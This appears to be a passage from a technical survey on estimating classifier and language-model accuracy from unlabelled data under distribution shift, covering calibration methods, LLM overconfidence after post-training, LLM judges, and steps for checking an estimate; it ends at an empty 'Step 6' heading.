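LaSCal always beats a temperature fitted on the source, but it clearly beats the best alternative only on CIFAR-100. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed that its temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, and suspected that the optimisation was the cause. A very high temperature can lower this calibration measure without making AC accurate. If 100 classes are equally common and the classifier gives each of them a probability of 0.01 for every input, each class occurs exactly as often as predicted, but AC is 1% whatever the classifier's accuracy.

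Rare classes make the weights unreliable. The estimated calibration error was accurate only with about 4,000 or more inputs, and with 1,000 it tended to be too high. LaSCal also did better than source temperature scaling when the Amazon reviews came from new users and the wildlife photographs from new locations, so it can tolerate some violation of its assumption.

### Calibrating on perturbed source data

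Salvador and colleagues' own method creates labeled shifted data. It takes a set of held-out source images, makes five increasingly pixelated copies of the set, and fits a separate temperature to the original and to each copy. For a new target dataset, it uses the temperature of the set whose mean confidence is closest to the target's. They call this Surrogate Adaptive Calibration (SAC). A simpler version, Surrogate Temperature Scaling (STS), fits one temperature to all six sets together and doesn't use the target data.

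SAC assumes that pixelated data and real shifted data with the same mean confidence have the same calibration error. DoC's regression on artificial corruptions relies on much the same assumption. If a pixelated copy had a mean confidence of 0.755 and an accuracy of 0.54, with outputs like those in the running example, SAC would remove the error in case A but make AC 21.5 points too low in case B.

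Salvador and colleagues report ECE in percentage points:

| Target data | No correction | Temperature fitted on source | SAC | STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, most similar version | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet sketches | 22.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Office-Home, average of 12 shifts | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Renderings to photographs, average of 6 networks | 22.8 | 23.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

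The paper doesn't report the error of AC, but that error can't exceed the ECE. On the sketches, AC could therefore be off by at most 10.7 points after SAC, compared with 22.3 before any correction.

The Office-Home results show how SAC can miss confident errors. For networks trained on artistic images, SAC gave the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling on all three target styles, including 28.1 points on clip art. SAC had presumably matched these targets to the unperturbed source images because the networks' mean confidence was still high. It applied no extra correction on clip art, where the calibration error was largest.

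### Temperatures that depend on the confidence quantile

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give each input its own temperature:

$$T(x)=a\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)+b.$$

Here $q(x)$ is the fraction of source predictions whose confidence is no higher than that of $x$. The method, QaTS, fits the positive numbers $a$ and $b$ by minimising log loss on labelled source data. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, an input at the 10th percentile of confidence would get a temperature of 2.8, and one at the 90th percentile would get 1.2. QaTS therefore shrinks the logits of the least confident predictions by the largest factor.

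Chakraborty and colleagues argue that this should still work after a shift, because shifts often change the size of confidences while mostly preserving their order. Preserving the order isn't quite enough, though, because the formula compares each target confidence with the source confidences. Suppose a shift doubles every logit in a two-class task, raising an input's confidence from 0.75 to 0.90. Its rank among the target inputs stays the same, but its rank among the source confidences generally rises. The input would then get a lower temperature when it needs a higher one. Ranking target inputs against each other would avoid this problem, but would also hide any general fall in confidence.

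QaTS does not help in case A. The classifier is already calibrated on the source data, so the fit would make $a$ almost 0 and $b$ almost 1, and AC would stay 21.5 points too high.

On corrupted images it did much better than a single temperature. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted both to clean CIFAR-100 images and tested them on corrupted ones, using a Vision Transformer. These are the ECEs in percentage points:

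| Test images | No calibration | Single temperature | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.8 | 9.4 | 2.3 |
| Mildest corruption | 15.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Severest corruption | 33.0 | 29.3 | 9.9 |

QaTS already had some of this advantage on the clean images, but its ECE also rose much less from clean to severely corrupted images, by 7.6 points instead of 19.8. A likely reason is that corruption lowered many confidences, and QaTS then lowered them further. ECE varied widely around its average, though. Under the most severe corruption, it was only 3.3 points for zoom blur but about 20 for low contrast and two kinds of noise.

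### Distance from the training data

A confident prediction deserves less trust if the input is unlike anything in the training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a check for this to ATC:

1. For each input, take the network's internal features just before its last layer.
2. Compute the average distance from these features to those of the 25 nearest training inputs.
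3. Set a distance threshold that 99% of the source validation inputs fall below.
4. Count a target prediction as correct only if its confidence is above ATC's threshold and its distance is below the distance threshold.

A variant sets a separate distance threshold for each class. The check needs no shifted data for tuning and works with an existing model.

Distance checks and importance weighting suit different shifts. In case A, hard inputs make up 10% of the source inputs at confidence 0.95. A distance threshold that accepts 99% of source inputs would accept most of these hard inputs, so the check would barely change the estimate. Importance weighting can handle them because some of them have labels in the source data. When the target contains inputs unlike any in the source, there are no similar source examples to weight, but a distance check can still reject those inputs.

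Roschewitz and Glocker tested the check on 259 ImageNet models and on 18 or 30 models for each of the other tasks, all calibrated on source data first. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for some of the tasks.

| Shift | ATC | ATC with distance check | With class-wise distances | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 19.0 |
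| Tissue slides, new staining | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| PACS, photographs to other styles | 46.0 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

Across all the tasks, the class-wise version had a median error 30% lower than ATC's. Its errors on house numbers and PACS are still far too large to base a deployment decision on, and COT does at least as well on both.

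The check made the estimate worse for the wildlife cameras. Some species were missing from the validation images, so the distance threshold didn't reflect the full range of normal inputs, and many classes had too few images for a threshold of their own.

Treating every distant input as an error can also make the accuracy estimate too low. If 30% of target inputs lie beyond the threshold and the classifier gets half of them right, the check could lower the estimate 15 percentage points too far. It can only lower ATC's estimate, so it makes any existing underestimate worse. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that this can happen under heavy shifts such as those in PACS. They argue that a low estimate, which prompts an audit, is safer than a high one. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, but less so for a team comparing two models that extract different features.

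### Borrowing a foundation model's predictions

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* brings in a second opinion from CLIP or SigLIP. The raw similarities from these models give nearly uniform probabilities, so the proposed method, FRAP, first has to sharpen them. It does this by comparing them with the predictions of the base model, which is the classifier under evaluation:

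1. Divide the foundation model's similarities by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. Choose the $\tau$ that brings its probabilities closest to the base model's on the unlabelled target data, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each input, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident.
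3. Score each input by $\sum_j p_j r_j$, where $p$ is the base model's prediction and $r$ is the average from step 2.
4. Apply ATC to these scores instead of to confidences, with a threshold fitted on source data.

The temperature $\tau$ has a large effect on confidence. In the earlier example with ten classes, the raw similarities gave the best class a confidence of 0.11. A $\tau$ of 0.01 would raise it to more than 0.999.

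Copying the base model's confidence could also copy its overconfidence. The paper acknowledges this overconfidence but argues that the base model's confidences are still a better guide than nearly uniform ones.

An example shows when the overconfidence carries over. Suppose a two-class base model has a confidence of 0.95 on every target input but classifies only 60% of them correctly. Suppose also that the foundation model has the same confidence on every input, so $\tau$ sets one confidence for all its predictions.

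| | Foundation model makes the same errors | Foundation model is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the base model | 100% | 60% |
| Foundation model's fitted confidence | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Score where they agree | 0.905 | 0.79 |
| Score where they disagree | none | 0.70 |
| Average score | 0.905 | 0.75 |

If the two models make the same errors, the foundation model takes on the base model's full confidence, and the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the foundation model is always right, the 40% disagreement lowers its fitted confidence to 0.63. The average score is still 15 points above the accuracy. The threshold can remove this remaining overconfidence only if it lies between 0.70 and 0.79. If it lies below 0.70, FRAP counts every prediction as correct.

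In the experiments, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with 6.7 for COTT, 8.5 for ATC and 12.3 for AC. With CLIP, its error was much lower than ATC's on newly collected CIFAR-10 images (2.1 points against 12.0) but much higher than AC's on shifted digits (12.4 against 2.0).

No experiment tests directly whether overconfidence carries over. The closest one compares the fitted temperature with a fixed one, which can't carry over anything from the base model. With SigLIP, the fixed temperature had a clearly lower average error, 5.7 points instead of 7.3. With CLIP, the averages were almost equal, at 6.6 points for a fixed $\tau$ of 0.01 and 6.5 for the fitted one. But the fitted temperature did worse on 11 of the 18 groups of data, and its slight lead came mostly from large gains on the four CIFAR groups. These results are consistent with some overconfidence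 carrying over, though a fitted temperature could do worse for other reasons.

In another of the paper's experiments, replacing the foundation model's predictions with random ones raised FRAP's average error only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. Most of FRAP's advantage over AC therefore doesn't depend on information from the foundation model. The thresholded score probably accounts for much of it, since ATC also improves greatly on AC by using a threshold. Using CLIP's actual predictions reduced the error by about another 1.6 points.

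## Language models: answer probabilities and automated judges

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it applies a softmax to tens of thousands of logits, one for every token in its vocabulary. If a question has a fixed list of options, these logits give a confidence much as an image classifier's do, and the average confidence over unlabelled questions again estimates accuracy. Estimating accuracy this way is harder when answers are free text, and also after post-training, the extra training that turns a "base" model into a chat assistant.

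### Confidence in a multiple-choice answer

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, keep only the probabilities of the tokens that name an option and divide by their sum:

$$s=\frac{p_{\hat y}}{\sum_{y}p_y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the option with the largest probability. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and gives the other half to words such as "The" or "Sure". Its confidence in A is $0.30/0.50=0.60$. Without the division, AC would treat the chance of opening with "Sure" as doubt about the answer.

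The division helps less if the model nearly always opens with "Sure", because the confidence then depends on the tiny probability left for other tokens. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that post-trained models usually open conversationally and that their first-token probabilities match accuracy poorly.

### One answer, many wordings

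The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give an answer probability of about 0.35. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. A model that always names Paris as the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and a full sentence.

One remedy is Platt scaling, which learns the right scale from labels. Hao and colleagues compute $\bar z$, the average logit of the tokens the model chose, and use $\sigma(a\bar z+b)$ as the confidence, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to answers labeled right or wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects, this reduced ECE on new questions from 0.183 to 0.090. The new questions came from the same distribution as the labeled ones, so the experiment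 didn't test calibration under distribution shift.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group answers by meaning instead. They sample 50 answers to each question, use a program or another language model to group equivalent ones, and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 30 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.60.

This confidence is for the majority answer, whose accuracy can differ from that of a single sample. Anyone who uses this method has to decide which accuracy they want to estimate. Suppose 60% of a model's samples are right on each question. The majority answer is then always right, and AC underestimates its accuracy by 40 points. But a user who asks once gets a right answer 60% of the time, which is exactly AC.

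### How post-training changes calibration

Base models learn by minimising log loss on text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that, because miscalibration raises log loss, training should already have removed any miscalibration that was easy to correct. The argument requires that the model can predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, gives a different incentive. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives the first answer with probability $s$ earns on average

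$$0.6\,s+0.4\,(1-s)=0.4+0.2\,s.$$

This is highest at $s=1$, where the confidence is 1 and the accuracy is 0.6. Real training may stop well short of this limit. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds that a confident wrong guess receives the same reward as abstaining.

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report made the effect widely known with two plots showing good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six newer models on MMLU before and after post-training. They also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the assistant's.

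| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
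| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

ECE rose for every model, mostly because of post-training rather than the template. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) warns that a difference in accuracy alone can change a calibration score. That can't explain the rise here, because the post-trained models were more accurate, which by the bias identity should have made them less overconfident.

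The paper describes its ECE figures as covering the probabilities of all four options, but they probably cover only the chosen answers. The smaller Gemma model's reported Brier score, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, is 0.416 with the template. At 58% accuracy, a score over all four options couldn't exceed 0.36. The distinction matters because the signed gap over all four options would be zero for any model, since their probabilities sum to one and exactly one option is right. If the figures do cover only the chosen answers, AC would be close to 100%, because the model's ECE and Brier score both nearly equal its error rate of 0.419, as they would if it gave every answer a confidence of 1.

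Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then showed the models identical answers, either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident they were in them. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher across the six models when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Some wrong answers got almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's message, but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own reply. Putting the answer in the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence, but the results also mean that formatting alone can change AC.

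Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a similar sensitivity when they held each answer fixed and varied how they measured its confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of five open models and four datasets, the measurement protocol determined whether token probabilities or stated confidence did better. Source and target confidences are comparable only if they come from the same prompt and method.

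Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open-ended trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were underconfident on mathematics, because their most frequent answer was often correct even though it led by only a narrow margin. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones, so AC could underestimate or overestimate their accuracy.

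The evidence that reinforcement learning itself causes the overconfidence is limited. Most chat models go through several stages of post-training, so comparing the first version with the last doesn't show which stage is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one trained on example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This method is related to reinforcement learning with human feedback, but the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't test rewards for correct answers.

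### Estimating accuracy on unlabelled tasks

Fu and colleagues tested AC and ATC on language models. They gave four base models a few worked examples of a task and estimated accuracy on the rest of its questions, using other, labelled tasks as source data. They also trained a small "meta-model" to predict a task's accuracy from its whole distribution of confidences. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for MMLU and for a more varied collection of multiple-choice tasks. The last column gives the error from using the average accuracy on the labelled tasks as the estimate.

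| | AC | AC, fitted temperature | ATC | Meta-model (boosted trees) | Average of other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 5.5 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 5.1 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| MMLU, OPT-6.7B | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, OPT-13B | 6.2 | 4.4 | 24.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Varied, LLaMA-7B | 6.9 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| Varied, LLaMA-13B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
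| Varied, OPT-6.7B | 13.4 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| Varied, OPT-13B | 7.1 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 2.5 | 11.5 |

ATC usually beat AC on images but is far worse here, probably because its threshold comes from a different task. If a model's confidences lie around 0.4 on one task and 0.7 on another, applying the first task's threshold to the second counts almost every answer as correct, while doing the reverse counts almost none.

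The temperature in the table was chosen to make AC most accurate on the labelled tasks, not to minimise log loss. It reduced AC's error for both OPT models but nearly tripled it for LLaMA-13B on MMLU, so even a temperature fitted directly to AC's accuracy may not transfer. The OPT results on MMLU are weak evidence about any method, because those models scored about 27%, where guessing gives 25%, and the average accuracy on the other tasks was hard to improve on as an estimate.

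Across all their tests, including free-text questions, Fu and colleagues found that the meta-model estimated accuracy about as well as labelling 40 examples of the new task. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar approach on 13 free-text tasks and five models. ATC was off by 31 to 41 points and the meta-models by 4 to 9. Using the average score on the labelled tasks as the estimate was off by 6 to 9, so the meta-models' advantage over it was modest. The study didn't include AC.

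These comparisons are old for the field. Fu and colleagues deliberately left out post-trained models, and no model in either study has more than 13 billion parameters. Whether AC would do as well on a current chat model is an open question, but the calibration results above suggest that it often wouldn't without a correction.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tries to correct confidence without target labels by fitting it to whether a model's repeated answers agree. When the language of the questions changed, the method's expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. However, agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

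Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, train a separate probe on labelled source questions to predict whether an answer is right, using more information than the confidence alone. They run the probe on unlabelled target questions and fit an isotonic regression from the original confidence to the probe's predictions. They prove that the repair depends on the probe's average error at each confidence value, so errors that cancel there do no harm. Isotonic regression preserves the mean of what it is fitted to, so AC on those questions after the repair equals the probe's average prediction. The regression therefore adds nothing to the probe's own accuracy estimate, which is off by the probe's average bias on the target.

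### When another model grades the answers

A common way to evaluate free-text answers is to have a second language model, the judge, give each answer a probability of being correct. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy, and the bias identity applies with the judge's probabilities in place of confidences.

Suppose a judge scores each answer 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is 90%, the judge's average score, which serves as the accuracy estimate, is 88.5%. If the accuracy falls to 50%, the estimate is 62.5%, because there are more wrong answers for the judge to pass. A judge could in principle score every wrong answer 0, which a softmax confidence can't do. But a judge can also make the same mistakes as the model, and then it passes the errors that the model makes with confidence.

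### Recalibrating judges across tasks

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a correction fitted to a judge on one task works on another. They used eight tasks of 40 questions each, including mathematics, code, summaries and yes-or-no questions. Two small models wrote the answers. Thirteen judges received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and returned a number between 0 and 1. Twelve of the judges were open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the thirteenth was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

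For every judge and ordered pair of tasks, Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on 24 labelled answers from the source task and tested them on 24 from the target. Another 16 target answers provided labels for comparison methods. The whole study has 1,176 transfers. These are the average results for the main 448, which involve the eight smallest judges:

| Correction | Brier score on target | Transfers made worse |
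|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Temperature, one source task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, all other tasks pooled | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, one source task | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0.362 | 34% |
| Label-shift correction | 0.437 | 49% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |

Much of temperature scaling's apparent success in transfer may come from making the scores uninformative. A high temperature pushes every score towards 0.5, and a judge that always wrote 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. With scores near 0.5, the estimated accuracy would be near 50% on every task. The better judges give clearer evidence. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse, while Platt scaling with 16 target labels reduced the average Brier score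 from 0.299 to 0.181. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but a single judge is weak evidence.

Afrin and Shihab also tested the assumptions behind the unlabelled corrections. Importance weighting worked on an artificial covariate shift they created, so their implementation was sound, but it changed nothing on the real tasks. A classifier based on the words in the questions could separate source from target almost perfectly, so the tasks had no usable overlap in that representation. The weights were nearly equal after the researchers capped the largest ones. There might be more overlap in a representation based on meaning, but they didn't try one.

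The label-shift correction likewise helped under an artificial label shift but did harm on the real tasks. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the real shifts aren't label shifts. This is plausible, but the correction started from the source-fitted Platt scores, which were already poor, and had only 16 target scores to estimate the new accuracy from.

They also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two tasks predicts that a correction will fail. This difference had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). The correlation fell to 0.09 when the second model wrote the answers.

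Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so individual results are very noisy. The judges also saw a reference answer, which is usually unavailable in label-free evaluation. The paper reports Brier scores and ECE but not the error of the average score. The uncorrected ECE averaged 0.393, so the estimated accuracy could have been off by as much as 39 points on average, or by far less if the judges' errors cancelled out.

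## Checking an estimate before relying on it

A team can rule out many bad estimates before labeling any target data. The six steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Only the last step measures accuracy on the target data, so only it can reliably distinguish case A of the running example (accuracy 54%) from case B (75.5%).

### Step 1: Measure the gap on source data

A practitioner can compute the signed gap and the ECE on labelled source data, before and after calibration. These examples should not have been used to train the network or fit the calibration. If a gap remains after calibration, AC is biased even without a shift. A large ECE with a gap near zero is also a warning, because errors that cancel on the source may not cancel on the target.

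Small gaps can be due to chance. On the source data of the running example, confidence minus correctness has a standard deviation of 0.39, so the standard error of a measured gap is 1.2 points with 1,000 labels and 3.9 points with 100.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, propose another indicator of overconfidence, the Calibrated Size Ratio (CSR). It adds up the wrong predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones:

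$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac1N\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}}\frac{1}{1-s_i}.$$

A calibrated classifier makes one error in 20 predictions at confidence 0.95, so each error there counts as 20, while an error at 0.50 counts as 2. The expected total is 1 for a calibrated classifier and higher for an overconfident one. In the running example, CSR is 1 on the source data and in case B, and 3.02 in case A.

Computing CSR requires labels because the formula depends on which predictions are wrong. The "risk probability" that Martin-Maroto and colleagues derive from CSR, which is one minus the p-value of a test for overconfidence, also requires labels. A team can therefore compute both indicators on source data or on the labelled sample in step 6, but not on unlabelled target data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that a safe result can be misleading once the data shift.

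CSR also measures something different from the signed gap, and is better suited to deciding whether to trust individual confident predictions. In case C, AC is exactly right because the gaps cancel, but CSR is 1.51. A single wrong prediction with confidence 0.999999 among 1,000 would add 1,000 to CSR but could raise AC by at most 0.1 percentage points.

CSR reveals a weakness of isotonic regression, which gives the top group of predictions a confidence of exactly 1 if every prediction in that group was correct in the calibration data. Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested boosted trees on 15 datasets. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets without calibration, none after Platt scaling and ten after isotonic regression.

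### Step 2: Test the estimator on labelled shifts

The next check is to try the whole method on labelled data that differ from the source in the way the target probably will. For the hospital with its own imaging protocol, these could be scans from a third hospital. For a fraud model, they could be last year's payments, whose labels have since arrived. Artificial noise and blur are a poor substitute, since several estimators did well on them but badly on natural shifts.

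A team checking an estimate should report its error in percentage points, with the sign, and include the worst case as well as the average. The correlation with true accuracy is also worth reporting, but not in place of the error. The test batches should be as small as the ones the team will monitor.

Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that, at minimum, an estimator's mean absolute error should be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. If accuracy fell by five points and the estimator is off by six on average, assuming no change would have been more accurate.

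Accuracy may also be the wrong figure to test. If 5% of patients have a disease, a classifier that never detects it has an accuracy of 95%. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested estimates of seven measures on chest X-rays:

- accuracy
- recall, the share of diseased patients the classifier finds
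- specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears
- balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity
- precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- AUC, the chance that a diseased patient gets a higher score than a healthy one.

They trained classifiers for three conditions (fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung) on each of three public collections, then tested each classifier on its own collection and the other two. They compared several versions of DoC and ATC with an extension of AC to these measures. Their own versions of DoC and ATC apply a separate correction or threshold to positive and negative predictions, estimate how many of each are right, and compute the measures from those counts.

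Averaged over all the methods, the error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 points on a classifier's own collection and about 5 points on the other collections. The version of ATC with separate thresholds did best overall. The extension of AC failed badly on precision and F1, which Flühmann and colleagues attribute to poor calibration. They left temperature scaling out of the main comparison because it brought no conclusive improvement in preliminary tests.

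They then created two artificial shifts. For the covariate shift, they added white bars to the sides of some images, so that the presence or absence of the bars matched the diagnosis in 80% of the training images. The classifier learned to rely on the bars. When fewer than 80% of test images followed this pattern, performance fell, and the estimates fell too little. When more than 80% followed it, the estimates were too low. ATC again gave the most accurate estimates.

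In the prevalence-shift test, the share of positive cases was varied from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. Every method performed poorly. The versions that count positive and negative predictions separately estimated accuracy, precision and F1 best, though their errors were still high. The simpler versions of ATC and DoC did better on measures such as recall, which don't depend on how common the disease is.

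Precision is hard to estimate here because it depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Its precision is 73% when 38% of patients have the disease, but only 19% when 5% do. If it makes a positive prediction whenever its predicted probability of disease is at least 0.5, the average confidence of its positive predictions can't fall below 0.5. At 5% prevalence, an estimate of precision based on that average will be too high by about 31 points or more.

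Flühmann and colleagues conclude that their methods estimate clinical measures reliably under real shifts. That conclusion seems too strong for accuracy, because an average error of five points could hide a decline that matters to patients.

### Step 3: Compare AC and ATC

AC and ATC take almost no computation, so it makes sense to calculate both. If they differ by $d$ points, at least one of them is wrong by $d/2$ or more. In the running example they are 0.755 and 0.70, so at least one is off by 2.75 points or more, but the comparison doesn't show which.

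Agreement between average thresholded confidence (ATC) and average confidence (AC) is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates use the same confidences. If a shift leaves the distribution of confidences unchanged, ATC and calibrated AC both return the source accuracy, no matter how many new errors the classifier makes.

Two results from Kivimäki and colleagues' synthetic data show how misleading the comparison can be. Both come from the largest covariate shift, which raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60%. Neither classifier had added calibration.

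| | True accuracy | Error of AC | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, circular boundary | 51.8% | 27.2 points | 28.2 points |
| XGBoost, linear boundary | 88.6% | 1.1 points | 6.1 points |

For naive Bayes, both methods gave estimates near 80%, within about a point of each other, but the classifier was barely better than random guessing. Their agreement would have falsely reassured a team using it. For XGBoost, the two estimates differed by several points, even though AC was about as accurate as chance variation allows.

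### Step 4: Compute an interval

Kivimäki and colleagues' Poisson binomial interval shows how far the accuracy of a batch could differ from AC by chance. If prediction $i$ has confidence $s_i$, the number of correct predictions, $K$, has mean and variance

$$E[K]=\sum_i s_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(K)=\sum_i s_i(1-s_i).$$

For three predictions with confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50, the chance that all are right is $0.95\times0.75\times0.50=0.356$. The chance of exactly two is 0.494, the sum over the three ways of getting one wrong. The chances of one and none are 0.144 and 0.006. Listing every combination is impossible for a batch of 500, but an algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform gives the exact distribution almost instantly. Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% interval. For large batches, this is close to

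$$\mathrm{AC}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)}.$$

Overconfidence on the target raises the interval's centre by the signed gap. It usually also makes the interval too narrow, because $s(1-s)$ shrinks as $s$ rises from 0.5 to 1. In case A, the interval for 1,000 inputs assumes a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while the true value is 1.5. This error matters far less than the centre being 21.5 points too high.

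In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on eight tabular datasets, including records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. On the ASSISTments source data, accuracy was 94.2% and the calibration error was only 0.26 points, so step 1 would have revealed no problem. After the shift, accuracy was 58.6%, but AC was still about 90%. At that level, the 95% interval for a batch of 500 extends at most 2.6 points either side of AC, while the actual accuracy of such batches varies by about 4.3 points either side of 58.6%.

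(The paper gives the spread of the estimation error there as 0.9 points, at two standard deviations. The accuracy of a batch of 500 would vary by more than that on its own, so 0.9 is probably the spread of the estimates. A team that took it for the size of the error would be badly misled.)

The same paper extends the method to precision, recall and F1. For a binary classifier, let $q_i$ be the probability that input $i$ is positive. Expected recall is approximately the sum of $q_i$ over the inputs predicted positive, divided by the sum of $q_i$ over all inputs. In simulations with batches of 100, this approximation differed from the exact expected value by less than 0.001 on average.

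Rare classes make these estimates unstable. In an unemployment dataset with 3.4% positive cases, a batch of 500 had only about 17 positives. The reported spread was 18 points for recall and 0.7 points for accuracy.

Across the eight datasets, before and after the shift, the error in estimated accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the calibration error, but this falls to about 0.68 without two badly miscalibrated cases. The error in estimated recall had a correlation of only 0.20 with the calibration error, so a small calibration error is much weaker evidence that the recall estimate is accurate.

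The interval also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a batch contains 500 scans, five from each of 100 patients, and the classifier gets all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. The standard deviation of the batch's accuracy is then more than twice what the formula gives, even with perfect calibration.

### Step 5: Look for unfamiliar inputs

Source data can't show how a classifier behaves on kinds of input they don't contain. Flühmann and colleagues recommend monitoring for distribution shifts alongside any performance estimate. Simple faults, such as changed units, missing values or unstandardised images, are worth checking for first. A distance check like the one described earlier can then count how many target inputs lie farther from the training data than 99% of source inputs do.

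About 1% of inputs should fail such a check if nothing has changed. Suppose 8% fail and the estimated accuracy on the rest is 75%. Overall accuracy could then be anywhere from 69%, if the classifier gets all the unfamiliar inputs wrong, to 77%, if it gets them all right. Reporting that range is more honest than including the classifier's confidences on those inputs in AC. The team can also send those inputs to a person.

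Passing the check doesn't validate the estimate, because the check misses familiar hard inputs that have merely become more common.

### Step 6: Label a small random sample

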